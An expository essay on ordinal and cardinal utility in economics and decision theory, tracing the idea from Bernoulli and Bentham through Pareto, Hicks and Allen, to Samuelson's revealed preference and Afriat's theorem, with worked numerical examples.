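# Ordinal and cardinal utility: what a utility function says about an agent's choices

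## What ordinal and cardinal utility mean

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to options, or to their outcomes, to represent an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for options the agent ranks higher. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers carries information, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them do too. A utility function can describe what a person will choose without measuring anything the person feels. The word "utility" is older than the ordinal and cardinal concepts, though, and writers of the 18th and 19th centuries associated it with pleasure, benefit and satisfaction, as many readers still do.

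People use utility numbers to predict which option an agent will choose and how good the agent expects things to be if it makes a given decision. Whether the numbers support either prediction depends on which facts about the agent they are based on and how much arithmetic those facts justify.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Suppose Ann can have tea, coffee or milk. Her preference relation is her ranking of the three drinks, including any ties. It is usually defined in terms of weak preference. Ann weakly prefers tea to coffee if she considers tea at least as good. She strictly prefers tea to coffee if she weakly prefers tea to coffee but not coffee to tea, and she is indifferent between them if she weakly prefers each to the other.

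Theorists normally require such a ranking to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, Ann weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity means, for example, that if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as milk, then she ranks tea at least as high as milk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes criticisms of both conditions. Completeness, for example, requires a person to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A reasonable person might have no view, which is different from thinking them equally good. How much this objection matters depends on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, completeness is nearly automatic, since someone who has to choose will choose something. If it is a judgment that explains the choice,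 as most philosophers in the field hold, a person may not have made that judgment.

Transitivity can fail when a person compares options on different features. A buyer might prefer car A to car B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks. The philosopher John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option does not depend on the alternatives. If the alternatives really do change how the buyer sees a car, the description of the option should include that change, and the preferences no longer form a cycle.

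A function u represents Ann's preferences when u(A) is at least as great as u(B) in exactly those cases where she weakly prefers A to B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. One way to build it is by counting. Give each drink the number of drinks in the set that it is at least as good as, itself included. If Ann strictly prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, tea gets 3, coffee 2 and milk 1. Completeness ensures that there is a verdict on every pair to count. Transitivity ensures that tea is at least as good as everything that coffee is at least as good as, so its count cannot be lower, and because her preference for tea is strict, tea itself adds one more. In the other direction, numbers have an order without gaps or circles, so no function of this kind can represent a ranking that has them. (With infinitely many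 options the two conditions are no longer enough.)

### Which changes to the numbers make no difference

The counting rule gave (3, 2, 1) for tea, coffee and milk, but (100, 2, 1) would represent Ann equally well because it puts the drinks in the same order. So far only the order of the numbers matters, and utility of this kind is called ordinal. Any increasing transformation, meaning any relabelling of the numbers that keeps their order, gives a function that represents her just as well.

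If (3, 2, 1) is also meant to show that, for Ann, the step from milk to coffee is as large as the step from coffee to tea, then (100, 2, 1) is wrong, because it makes the upper step 98 times the lower one. Doubling each number in (3, 2, 1) and adding 1 gives (7, 5, 3), which is still fine because both steps are 2. In general, a cardinal utility function u can be replaced only by functions of the form u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number. These replacements are called positive affine transformations, and they preserve every ratio of differences.

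Ann's ranking of three drinks is not enough to make the size of a step in utility a fact about her. That requires richer data, most often her choices between lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability.

The numbers (3, 2, 1) alone also don't show whether they are ordinal or cardinal. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) argued in *Basic Measurement Theory* that any assignment of numbers has a scale type only relative to the facts the numbers are supposed to represent.

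The classification of scales owes much to a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932, and after seven years of debate its members still disagreed, mainly about what measurement is. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) took up a more tractable question. It proposed classifying scales by how their values can be transformed without making the scale unfit for its purpose.

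Length allows the least freedom of the familiar cases. A 19-centimetre pencil is also 7.48 inches long, and the choice of unit is a convention. But if an arm is four times as long as the pencil in centimetres, it is four times as long in inches too. Length therefore has a ratio scale, which means the only allowed way to rescale its measurements is to multiply them all by the same positive constant.

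Everyday temperature has an interval scale because both its zero and its unit are conventions. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, raises it by only 36 per cent. Equal differences remain equal on both scales. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are both 10 degrees, and the same steps in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 86, are both 18. Temperature in kelvins has a ratio scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, because its zero is not arbitrary.

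Ordinal scales, such as the hardness scale for minerals, give only an order. A higher number means a harder mineral, but the sizes of the gaps between numbers mean nothing. Ordinal utility is a scale of this kind. Cardinal utility is an interval scale, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and Suppes and Zinnes list it with temperature and calendar dates. Usage varies somewhat, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies "cardinal" to ratio scales too. Most of decision theory does not need a ratio scale, because changing the unit and zero of a utility function never alters which act has the greater expected utility.

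### A test for claims about utility

Suppes and Zinnes turned this classification into a test. Applied to utility, a claim has content only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every allowed transformation of the numbers. A claim that fails this test has no content, but passing may not be sufficient, since they granted that one could argue for further conditions.

Here are four claims about Ann's drinks, checked against the three sets of numbers.

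| Claim | Tea 3, coffee 2, milk 1 | Tea 100, coffee 2, milk 1 | Tea 7, coffee 5, milk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea is better than coffee | true | true | true |
| Tea beats coffee by more than coffee beats milk | false | true | false |
| Coffee is twice as good as milk | true | true | false |
| The average of tea and milk is higher than coffee | false | true | false |

"Tea is better than coffee" is safe on any reading, since increasing transformations are by definition the ones that preserve it.

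"Tea beats coffee by more than coffee beats milk" has no content if the utility is ordinal, because changing the numbers while keeping their order can turn the claim from false to true. It does have content if the utility is cardinal. Under u′ = a·u + b, where a > 0, the gap between tea and coffee becomes a·(u(tea) − u(coffee)). The constant b cancels and every gap is multiplied by a, so the larger gap stays larger. The claim needs slightly less than cardinal utility, since it depends only on the order of the gaps. Suppes and Zinnes give an example: replacing 1, 2, 4, 8 with 1, 2, 5, 15 keeps the order of the gaps but changes their ratios. The gap from 2 to 4 is twice the gap from 1 to 2, while the gap from 2 to 5, which replaces it, is three times as large.

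Even cardinal utility doesn't support the claim that coffee is twice as good as milk for Ann. The claim holds for (3, 2, 1), but (7, 5, 3) is an equally good cardinal description of her preferences, which makes the ratio 5 to 3. If we subtract 2 from the original numbers, coffee scores 0 and milk scores −1, and "twice as good" is hard even to interpret. The claim would need a ratio scale, which has a natural zero, but Ann's preferences don't determine a zero of utility.

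One could stipulate that (3, 2, 1) is the official scale. The sentence would then be true, but only relative to an arbitrary choice of scale, just as "today is 1.1 times as hot as yesterday" can be true in Fahrenheit. It is usually better to name a baseline. "Moving from milk to tea is worth twice as much to Ann as moving from milk to coffee" compares two gaps, which are 2 and 1 on one scale and 4 and 2 on the other, so it is true on both.

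The last row matters most for what follows from utility theory, because expected utility is a probability-weighted average. Averages of ordinal utilities can't guide choice. With utilities (3, 2, 1), an even chance of tea or milk has the same average as coffee for certain, but with (100, 2, 1) its average is far higher, and an ordinal ranking gives no reason to prefer either result. Cardinal utility removes this problem, but that doesn't mean every sum of cardinal utilities makes sense. In the temperature examples of Suppes and Zinnes, one may compare the mean maximum for January with the mean maximum for February, but the claim that two days' maxima add up to more than a third day's fails the test. Both claims involve addition, but in the comparison of means the added constant b appears once on each side and cancels, while in the comparison of a sum with a single day it appears twice on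 one side and once on the other. So there can be no general rule about which operations a scale permits, and one has to check the whole claim.

### Three things people mean by "utility"

Passing the test doesn't settle what the numbers represent. They may represent satisfaction. *Utility* (Broome 1991) starts from Jeremy Bentham, who used the word for an object's tendency to produce pleasure or benefit or to prevent pain, and *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin 1997) uses "experienced utility" for the felt quality of an outcome. The numbers may instead represent choices, or the preferences behind them, without implying anything about feelings. Economic theory defines utility this way, and *Lessons from economics* traces mistakes to economists' habit of also using the word for a person's wellbeing. Or the numbers may represent the agent's estimate of how good things will be given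 a decision, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called desirability.

A person's choices, her own estimate of how things will go, and her enjoyment can rank the same options differently, even in ordinary cases. Suppose Ann dislikes the taste of tea but drinks it because she expects it to improve her health. A function that represents her choices ranks tea highest, and so does her estimate of how things will go, but a measure of how much she enjoys each cup ranks it lowest. Or suppose she drinks tea out of habit and would admit on reflection that coffee would be better for her. Then her choices still rank tea first, but her estimate no longer does.

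### Why an agent does not seek utility itself

If a utility function u represents Ann's preferences, it assigns the highest number to whatever she ranks highest. "Ann maximises u" therefore means only that she takes the option she ranks highest. When decision theorists describe agents as maximising utility, they are not describing a substance that agents try to accumulate, with tea and coffee as a means of getting it.

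Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry on a website of technical explanations, gives the example of an agent that assigns 8 to chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to none. The meaningful information in these numbers is that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60 per cent of the step from nothing to vanilla. If all the numbers are doubled, the agent "gets" 16 from a chocolate ice cream instead of 8, but it makes the same choices and eats the same ice cream. If utility were a further good that the agent wanted, the doubling would make it better off. For the same reason, there is no fact about how much utility an agent has gathered over its life.

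An agent cannot grow tired of utility, because its utilities already reflect any declining appetite for a good. In Arbital's example, one, two, three and four scoops of vanilla ice cream have utilities of 5, 7, 7.5 and 3. The third scoop adds less than the second, and the fourth makes the agent worse off by giving it a stomach ache. Saying that the agent also cares less about later units of utility would count the same decline twice.

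Some people want satisfaction, and their utility functions rank outcomes partly or wholly by how much of it each outcome provides. Someone who cares only about her children also has a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how the children fare.

The agent need not have any such numbers in mind either. Suppose the ice-cream eater chooses vanilla for certain over a 50 per cent chance of chocolate, but chooses a 70 per cent chance of chocolate over vanilla for certain, where missing out on chocolate means getting no ice cream. If the agent goes by expected utility, and vanilla has a utility of 5 and no ice cream 0, any utility for chocolate between about 7.14 and 10 fits these choices. The difference in utility between vanilla and chocolate could then be anything from about 43 to 100 per cent of the difference between no ice cream and vanilla. Only further choices, with chances of chocolate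 between 50 and 70 per cent, would narrow the range.

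## From amounts of pleasure to rankings, 1738 to 1934

In the ice-cream example, choices between chances of getting chocolate limited what the utilities could be. Daniel Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who brought utility into the study of gambling, started instead with an assumption about how much money is worth to a person and calculated which gambles that person should accept.

### Bernoulli's value of wealth

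In the early 1700s, mathematicians valued a gamble by its average payout in money. Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), objected that this rule makes a gamble worth the same to everyone. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000 and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.

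He proposed averaging the utility of the payouts instead. A gain of 1,000 ducats matters more to a pauper than to a rich man, and Bernoulli made this exact by assuming that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. One more ducat then adds twice as much utility at a wealth of 100 as at a wealth of 200. In symbols, when wealth x grows by a tiny amount dx, utility grows by b·dx/x, where b is a positive constant. Adding up these increases from a starting wealth of a gives

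u(x) = b·ln(x/a).

Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth, even a beggar's, so only a starving person could have zero wealth, where the logarithm is undefined. He also allowed for exceptions to the rule that a gain is worth less to a richer person. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats but needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would.

Suppose a man with 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on a fair coin toss. He will end up with 50 or 150 ducats, which is 100 on average. His average utility is

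½·b·ln(50/a) + ½·b·ln(150/a) = b·ln(√(50 × 150)/a),

which is the utility of having √7500, or about 86.6 ducats, for certain. By Bernoulli's reckoning, taking this fair bet is as bad for the man as losing 13.4 ducats. If he starts with 200 ducats and stakes the same 50, the loss is only about 6.4.

The constants a and b do not affect the answer, so Bernoulli's method needs only cardinal utility. Ordinal utility would not be enough. In a 1728 letter that Bernoulli quoted, another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had suggested that the worth of money might grow with its square root. The square root and the logarithm are increasing transformations of each other, and both rank larger sums above smaller ones. But if we use the square root of the man's total wealth in the example, the bet is worth 93.3 ducats to him instead of 86.6. He should therefore pay 10 ducats to get out of the bet if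 we use the logarithm, but not if we use the square root.

Bernoulli supported his theory with cases in which it agreed with common sense. In one, a merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, and five ships in a hundred are lost on the route. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is 500. By the logarithmic formula, the merchant should insure if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than 14,243 rubles gains by offering the policy. Both can gain from the same contract, which is hard to explain if they judge it only by the average amount of money they would end up with.

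The best-known case is the St Petersburg game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the average payout, so the average is infinite. Yet any reasonable person would sell Paul's place for 20 ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about 3 ducats to someone who owns 10, and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000. Cramer's square root, applied to the winnings alone, gives a little under 3. The game is good evidence against valuing a gamble by its average payout, but it gives little reason to prefer one of these curves to the other.

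### Bentham's sum of pleasures

Jeremy Bentham wanted to add pleasures up, which requires more than Bernoulli's cardinal utility. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he held that the value of a pleasure or pain to a person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, one also considers whether its pleasures are likely to lead to further pleasures or to pains, and how many people it affects. One then subtracts each affected person's pains from their pleasures and adds up the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgment or law, but he thought that actual deliberation would be more exact the closer it came to this procedure.

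Bentham's procedure needs a fixed zero. Suppose an act gives someone three experiences worth 4, 3 and −5. The balance is 2, so the act is good for her. If we put the zero one unit higher, the same experiences are worth 3, 2 and −6, and the balance is −1. He therefore needed a zero at the point where an experience is neither pleasant nor painful, as well as a common unit. A scale with both is a ratio scale.

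Bentham's chapter on measurement gives no unit for the intensity of pleasure, although clocks can measure its duration. He observed that when people put a value on land, they consider how long they will have it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. They ignore the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it.

### The marginalists and the search for a unit

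In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons in England, Carl Menger in Austria and Léon Walras in Switzerland made utility the basis of a theory of prices. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons described economics as a "Calculus of Pleasure and Pain" and compared its laws of exchange to the laws of the lever. He had written in 1866 that the amount of utility corresponds to the amount of pleasure produced.

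These economists explained the value of a good by its marginal utility, the utility that one more unit would add. The historian of economics Ivan Moscati (2005) recounts in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* that Jevons assumed the marginal utility of each good is positive but falls as a person gets more of it. Jevons also assumed that the utilities of different goods add up, so that the utility of bread does not depend on how much butter the person has.

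Jevons derived a condition for the end of trading from these assumptions. For each trader, the ratio of the marginal utilities of two goods must equal the rate at which the goods exchange. Suppose another loaf would add three times as much utility as another egg, and a loaf exchanges for two eggs. The trader then gains by giving up eggs for bread. As the trader exchanges more eggs, the marginal utility of bread falls and that of eggs rises, until another loaf would add only twice as much utility as another egg.

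Francis Edgeworth, an Irish economist, objected in 1881 to the idea that the utilities of goods add up. He let the utility of each good depend on the amounts of the others, and invented indifference curves, each joining combinations of goods that a person likes equally. His theory was more realistic, but it no longer implied the useful result, which followed from Jevons's assumptions, that a person always buys less of a good when its price rises. According to Moscati, most economists knew that adding utilities was unrealistic but kept doing it until others had worked out the more general theory.

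Moscati (2013) argues in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras really cardinalists?* that these early marginalists were not cardinalists, although histories of economics usually call them that. For Jevons, Menger and Walras, measuring something meant choosing a unit and finding how many units the thing contained, as one measures a table with a ruler. They therefore asked whether utility had a unit and whether one utility could be, say, three times another. Modern cardinal utility needs only comparisons of differences between utilities, and Moscati did not find them looking for such comparisons. He found the same conception of measurement in psychology, mathematics and the other disciplines he surveyed for the years 1870 to 1910. Herfeld notes in *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati's Historical Account* that his later book extends the claim to Edgeworth and Alfred Marshall.

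The American economist Irving Fisher tried to construct a unit of utility in 1892. Lenfant describes the method in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*. Suppose a consumer's 100th loaf of bread adds as much utility as a small extra quantity of oil, and the 150th loaf adds as much as half that quantity. If the quantity is small enough, half the oil gives half the utility. The 100th loaf then has twice the marginal utility of the 150th, and the marginal utility of the 150th can serve as the unit. But Fisher recognised that the method works only if the utilities of the goods are independent. If having more bread changes the utility of oil, then oil is not a fixed measure for comparing the loaves.

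Lenfant doubts that the marginalists were so far from modern cardinal utility. Adding a constant to every total utility leaves marginal utilities and their ratios unchanged, so the marginalists' theory of exchange never needed a natural zero. He is right about what their equations required, but this is compatible with Moscati's claim, which concerns what the marginalists thought counted as measuring utility. Jevons conceded that nobody could measure utility but still treated it as a quantity.

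### Pareto starts from the ranking

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who succeeded Walras in Lausanne, found a way to do without a unit of pleasure. From 1900 on, he took a person's preferences as the starting point. If we know her indifference curves and which of any two she prefers, we can give each curve a number, with higher numbers for the curves she likes better. Pareto's utility is an index of this kind.

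As with Ann's drinks, any other numbers in the same order would describe the person's behaviour equally well, so that behaviour cannot determine a single utility function. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, Hicks and Allen (1934) stressed that Pareto had proved this, and that giving up measurable utility was therefore more than a matter of methodological preference.

Pareto was not entirely consistent. In an article of 1900 he tried to base demand on observable choices alone, an approach that Paul Samuelson took up in the 1930s with his theory of revealed preference. In his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) he kept utility as a ranking index, but he still wrote of diminishing marginal utility and defined complementary goods by how one good affects the marginal utility of another. Both ideas depend on the sizes of differences in utility, which have no meaning in a ranking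 index.

### Hicks and Allen rebuild demand theory

In 1934 the British economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen set out to finish what Pareto had begun. They checked which of the main concepts of demand theory depended on measurable utility and looked for replacements.

Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution. For goods X and Y, this is the amount of Y that would leave a person neither better nor worse off after losing a small unit of X. The definition requires only that she can rank combinations of goods.

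Take a consumer with an income of 12. Good X costs 1 per unit, good Y costs 2, and the utility function u = xy represents her preferences, where x and y are the amounts she buys. If she spends everything, x + 2y = 12, so x = 12 − 2y and

xy = 12y − 2y² = 18 − 2(y − 3)².

This is greatest when y = 3, so she buys 6 units of X and 3 of Y. The table compares that purchase with others she could afford, using two more utility functions.

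| Purchase (x, y) | xy | ln x + ln y | (xy)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 16 | 2.77 | 4,096 |
| (6, 3) | 18 | 2.89 | 5,832 |
| (8, 2) | 16 | 2.77 | 4,096 |
| (10, 1) | 10 | 2.30 | 1,000 |

All three functions give the choice (6, 3), because ln x + ln y equals ln(xy), and both the logarithm and the cube are increasing transformations of xy. They also give the same choice as each other at any other income and prices.

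The marginal rate of substitution explains why she stops at (6, 3). With u = xy, the marginal utility of X is y and that of Y is x. At (6, 3) these are 3 and 6, so half a unit of Y makes up for the loss of one unit of X. This matches the market rate, since X costs half as much as Y. At (4, 4), a unit of X is worth one unit of Y to her, but she can give up one unit of Y and buy two of X, so she gains by moving to (6, 3).

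To see that the choice of utility function makes no difference to this rate, let v = F(u) be an increasing transformation of u with a positive derivative F′. By the chain rule,

∂v/∂x = F′(u)·∂u/∂x and ∂v/∂y = F′(u)·∂u/∂y.

Dividing one by the other cancels F′(u), so the ratio of marginal utilities is the same for v as for u. In the example it is y/x for all three functions. The marginal rate of substitution also stays the same under increasing transformations that have no derivative, because it is the steepness of the indifference curve, and changing the numbers on the curves doesn't move them.

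Diminishing marginal utility does not survive in the same way. Differentiating ∂v/∂x once more gives

∂²v/∂x² = F′(u)·∂²u/∂x² + F″(u)·(∂u/∂x)².

The second derivative F″ of an increasing transformation can be positive or negative. If it is positive and large enough, the marginal utility of X rises under v even though it falls under u. Suppose our consumer has 3 units of Y, and her amount of X goes from 5 to 6 and then to 7. Under xy, her utility rises by 3 each time. Under ln x + ln y, it rises by 0.18 and then by 0.15, and under (xy)³, by 2,457 and then by 3,429. Her marginal utility of X is constant, falling or rising depending on which function we use, although all three represent the same preferences.

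Hicks and Allen replaced diminishing marginal utility with a condition on the indifference curves. As a person gives up X for just enough Y to stay equally well off, each further unit of X must take more Y to replace. In the example, the curve through (6, 3) is xy = 18. Going from 6 units of X to 5 takes 0.6 extra units of Y, and going from 5 to 4 takes another 0.9. Hicks and Allen called this an increasing marginal rate of substitution. Textbooks now call it diminishing because they follow the curve in the opposite direction. Without this condition, a point where the marginal rate of substitution equals the price ratio could be the worst purchase on the budget line instead of the best.

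Like diminishing marginal utility, the old definition of complementary goods depends on which utility function represents the consumer's ranking. Edgeworth and Pareto called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competing if it lowers it. Under xy, the marginal utility of X is y, so the goods are complementary. The functions ln x + ln y and −1/(xy) are increasing transformations of xy, so they give the same ranking. But under ln x + ln y, the marginal utility of X is 1/x, which does not depend on y. Under −1/(xy), it is 1/(x²y), which falls as y rises, so the goods compete. Hicks and Allen's replacement definition involves at least three goods. Y is complementary with X against Z if, when X becomes cheaper, and leaving aside the resulting gain in real income, the consumer buys more of both X and Y and less of Z.

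Their theory also describes how purchases respond to a change in price. When X becomes cheaper, the consumer can afford more of everything, and X becomes a better buy than other goods. Hicks and Allen combined the two effects in a formula:

price elasticity of X = k × income elasticity of X + (1 − k) × elasticity of substitution.

Here k is the share of income she spends on X. The price elasticity is the percentage by which her purchases of X rise when its price falls by 1 per cent, and the income elasticity is the percentage by which they rise when her income grows by 1 per cent. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily she replaces one good with the other along an indifference curve. In the example, k is one half and the income elasticity and elasticity of substitution are both 1, so the price elasticity is also 1. Eugen Slutsky, a Russian economist, had separated the same two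 effects in 1915, but Hicks and Allen apparently did not know of his article, according to Baumol (1972) in *John R. Hicks' Contribution to Economics*.

The formula also covers the case in which a poor family buys less bread when bread gets cheaper. Suppose the family spends 60 per cent of its income on bread and prefers other food when it can afford it, with an income elasticity for bread of −1. If its elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the price elasticity is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. Jevons's assumptions rule this case out, but it is consistent with a ranking of combinations of goods.

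### What the ranking leaves out

The ordinal theory therefore predicts purchases at given prices as well as the theory of measurable utility did, without assuming that utility has a unit or that differences in utility have sizes.

With only a ranking, economists can no longer say how much better one option is than another. Our consumer prefers (6, 3) to (8, 2), but she buys the same things whether the utilities are 18 and 16 or 5,832 and 4,096. Economists also lose Bernoulli's advice about gambles. The logarithm and the square root rank sums of money in the same way, so a man can't use that ranking alone to decide whether to pay 10 ducats to get out of a bet.

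Edgeworth had defended measurable utility because theories of taxation and of settling industrial disputes depended on it. Hicks and Allen replied that economists could keep those theories as special cases of a wider theory by adding an ethical assumption. Their reply seems fair as far as it goes. An assumption that is useful in public finance isn't shown to be true by being useful, though its usefulness is a reason to look for evidence.

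Introspection may provide such evidence. Hicks and Allen's argument concerns what a person's behaviour can show, and people know things about themselves that their behaviour does not reveal. Someone may be quite sure that going from no meals a day to one would be a bigger improvement for her than going from three to four. Lenfant points out that Pareto himself assumed people can compare changes in this way. Slutsky concluded that conduct could not reveal whether marginal utility rises or falls, but he suggested that people might know by "internal evidence" whether two goods are complementary.

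An ordinalist can answer that such comparisons would not improve any prediction about purchases. This is a good reason to leave them out of the theory of demand, but it doesn't show that they are false or meaningless. A more serious objection is that the comparisons may be too coarse to yield cardinal utility. If a person can say only which of a few improvements is larger, her answers may settle the order of the gaps in utility but not their ratios.

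## Observed choices and comparisons of differences, 1934 to 1967

Economists responded to ordinal utility in two opposite ways. Some thought it still assumed too much about what goes on in a person's mind, and tried to rebuild the theory of demand from purchases alone. Others thought it left out something people know about themselves, and added comparisons such as "I prefer A to B more than I prefer C to D".

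### Samuelson starts from purchases

Hicks and Allen had removed marginal utility from the theory of demand, but they still assumed that a consumer's indifference curves are convex to the origin. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except because it leads to plausible predictions about purchases. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" even in the most modern work and proposed starting from purchases instead. Economists call this method revealed preference.

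His central assumption is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a consumer buys bundle a when she could have afforded a different bundle b, then she never buys b when she can afford a. In symbols, suppose she buys a at prices p and b at prices q, and write p·b for the cost of b at prices p. Then

if p·b ≤ p·a, then q·a > q·b.

A buyer violates it if she buys each of two bundles when she could have afforded the other. For example, at prices (1, 2) she buys the bundle (1, 2), which is one unit of good X and two of good Y, for 5, although the bundle (2, 1) would have cost 4. At prices (2, 1) she buys (2, 1) for 5, although (1, 2) would have cost 4.

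No increasing utility function, one that gives a higher number to more of either good, fits these purchases. On the first occasion she could have bought (2, 1) and spent the 1 left over on another unit of X, which makes (3, 1). She took (1, 2) instead, so an increasing function that explains her choice must satisfy u(1, 2) ≥ u(3, 1) > u(2, 1). The same reasoning for the second occasion gives u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 3) > u(1, 2), which contradicts the first result. Her tastes may have changed, or she may have made a mistake, but she did not maximise the same increasing utility function both times.

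The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss an inconsistency when there are three or more goods. Suppose Ann has 2 euros a day for drinks and buys one cup each day.

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of milk | Ann buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | tea |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | coffee |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | milk |

No two of these days' purchases violate the weak axiom. Ann passed up coffee for tea on Monday, but when she bought coffee on Tuesday she could not afford tea. Yet her choices show a preference for tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over milk on Tuesday, and milk over tea on Wednesday. In 1950 the Dutch-American economist Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom, which rules out such circles of any length. He also showed that, given some technical conditions, a utility function represents a consumer's purchases if they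 satisfy the strong axiom at all prices and incomes. Revealed preference therefore expresses in terms of purchases what the ordinal theory of demand assumes about rankings.

### Afriat's theorem

Economists have only finite lists of a consumer's purchases, since they can't observe the consumer at all possible prices. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem about such lists.

The theorem uses a condition that economists now call the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A purchase a is revealed at least as good as b if b cost no more than a when the consumer bought a. These steps can form a chain, as in Ann's week. The generalised axiom requires that if a chain leads from a to b, then a cost at least as much as b when the consumer bought b. This is slightly more lenient than the strong axiom because it allows for ties. For example, a consumer who likes (1, 2) and (2, 1)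 equally might buy one today and the other tomorrow at prices (1, 1), where both cost 3. This violates the strong axiom but not the generalised one.

By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some increasing utility function fits it. A function fits if each purchase has the highest utility among the bundles the consumer could afford at the time. The theorem also guarantees that if any increasing function fits, so does one that is continuous and concave. With a concave function, the utility of the average of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities, so the marginal utility of a good never rises as a person gets more of it.

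The proof constructs the function. Let bᵢ be the bundle that the consumer buys at prices pᵢ. Each purchase needs a utility level Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which acts as the marginal utility of money on that occasion. For every pair of purchases i and j, these numbers must satisfy

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ·(pᵢ·bⱼ − pᵢ·bᵢ).

Bundle j can have a higher utility than bundle i only if it costs more at prices pᵢ, and the difference in utility is then at most λᵢ for each extra unit of money. Afriat showed that numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ meeting this condition exist exactly when the generalised axiom holds. The utility of any bundle b is then the smallest of the values Uᵢ + λᵢ·(pᵢ·b − pᵢ·bᵢ). If the consumer could afford b on occasion i, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so the utility of b is at most Uᵢ, the utility of what she bought.

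Suppose our buyer had made her two purchases the other way round, taking (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). She would have spent 4 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 5. The numbers U₁ = U₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities and give

u(x, y) = min(x + 2y − 4, 2x + y − 4).

This function gives both bundles a utility of 0. But U₂ could also be 0.5, which puts (1, 2) above (2, 1), or −0.5, which puts it below, so the purchases do not determine how she ranks the two bundles. The levels Uᵢ and the numbers λᵢ are only one solution among many, so they do not measure utility or the marginal utility of money.

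The theorem's result about concavity bears on Samuelson's complaint. If any increasing utility function fits a finite list of purchases, a concave one does too. The list therefore cannot rule out diminishing marginal utility without ruling out every increasing utility function. The same is true of Hicks and Allen's condition on indifference curves, at least if the condition allows straight stretches. Evidence for these assumptions has to come from something other than purchases of this kind.

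### What passing the test predicts

If the buyer's preferences stay the same, her next purchase must be consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose that, after buying (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1), she has 3 to spend at prices (1, 1). She can still afford either of the old bundles, so she will not buy (2.5, 0.5), which would have cost only 3.5 on the first occasion, when she spent 4 on (2, 1). The same argument excludes every purchase with less than one unit of Y, and the second occasion excludes every purchase with less than one unit of X. So she will buy between 1 and 2 units of each good. Any purchase in that range that uses up her money is consistent with her earlier choices.

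This prediction rules out some choices, since without the earlier purchases she might have bought anything from 0 to 3 units of X. But if she has 12 to spend at prices (1, 1), we can't predict her choice from the earlier purchases. Every bundle that costs 12 now would have cost at least 12 on both earlier occasions, when she had only 4, so we can't infer from those purchases how she ranks such bundles. A prediction requires a further assumption, for example that she divides her spending between the two goods in the same proportions when she gets richer.

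Passing the test shows less when the consumer had fewer chances to fail it. If a consumer gets richer every year and relative prices hardly change, she could not have afforded this year's bundle in any earlier year. Her revealed preferences then cannot form a cycle, so she would pass even if she picked her purchases at random.

### A ranking that no utility function represents

Afriat's theorem shows that a utility function exists for any consistent finite list of purchases. But not every complete and transitive ranking has one. Suppose a man always prefers the combination with more bread, and compares the wine only when the amounts of bread are equal. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first is the same.

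If the amounts of bread can be any positive numbers, no utility function represents his ranking. Suppose that u did. For each amount x of bread, he prefers (x, 2) to (x, 1), so there is a gap between u(x, 1) and u(x, 2). If x′ is larger than x, he prefers (x′, 1) to (x, 2), so the gap for x′ lies entirely above the gap for x. Since the gaps don't overlap and each contains a fraction, we could match every amount of bread with a different fraction. This is impossible, because the fractions can be put in an infinite list and the positive numbers cannot.

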